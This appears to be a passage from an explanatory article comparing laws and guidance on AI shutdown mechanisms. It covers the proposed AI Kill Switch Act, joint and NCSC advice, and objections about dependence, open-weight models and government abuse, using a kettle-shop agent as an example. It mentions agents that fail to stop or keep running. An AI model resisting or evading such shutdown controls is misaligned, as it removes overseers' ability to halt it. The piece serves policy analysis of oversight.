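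| California's order (asks for recommendations) | The most advanced models | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Experts are to advise on independent checks |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 (advice) | Agents and the systems around them | It recommends a return to earlier versions | Yes, through separate identities | Yes | It recommends testing the response to incidents |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 (advice) | Agents and their connections | No mention in press reports | Only if other agents do not share the connection | Yes | No mention in press reports |

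Laws and official guidance cover the preservation of a run's state least. The weights and telemetry that the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve could help investigators understand what a model did. The kettle shop could not use them to find out which buyers are still owed money, because that list is in the shop's own harness. The rollback in the joint guidance returns a system to an earlier version that behaved well, but does not resume a run.

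The "yes" entries for different software mean only that the duty applies whichever framework a company uses. None of the texts appears to require one company's agent to obey a stop from another company, so the returns company could still refuse the shop's cancellation.

None of these laws or guidance documents requires a company to show, before an emergency, that it can stop its system. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, but its check would come only after a real order to stop, when a system that failed to stop would already have kept running. The joint guidance recommends that organisations test in advance how they would respond to a compromised agent. A stand-down drill would satisfy that recommendation, but nobody enforces the guidance.

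### Objections to a compulsory switch

Shutting down a widely used model would also stop the services that depend on it. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are especially exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup. But switching to a backup model would also keep a faulty agent running.

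Supporters also expect the switch to help business. In the statement from Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. Guccione expects customers to trust controls they can verify more than a vendor's assurances. Customers would need to see test results to verify those controls, but the bill exempts from disclosure nonpublic information that companies submit to the government.

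Paul worries that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. His concern seems fair for a bill that covers every "advanced" model, unless the bill defines that term precisely. It is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds exclude most software makers, although a prescription tool built on a covered model would stop working if that model were shut down.

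Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers cannot switch off downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a large company that hosts such a model for others, but probably not to a developer that only publishes the files or someone who runs a copy privately. The secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but the sponsors do not explain in their announcement how a switch could work on private copies. Guccione defends a switch more modestly, as an emergency baseline that would not cover every risk.

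A government might also use the power against a company it dislikes. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, which avoids this danger but relies on a company to stop its own product. Lieu and Moran would also have the company operate the switch, but it would have to obey an order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would get neither its own button nor direct access to the company's servers.

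The bill's sponsors reply that the government has already shut down models without such a law. Lieu's office calls the use of export controls against Anthropic awkward and argues for a clear authority and process. The bill would list the grounds for a shutdown, require a report to Congress and allow a court challenge. That would be better than another export order, but the bill does not forbid the government from using export controls again. The secretary would also decide whether an incident had occurred, and the bill defines lost control broadly enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions.

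The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company that receives the order. If an order required the model provider to suspend the kettle shop's account, the provider would have to notify the shop if practicable, but the shop would have to rely on the provider to contest the order.
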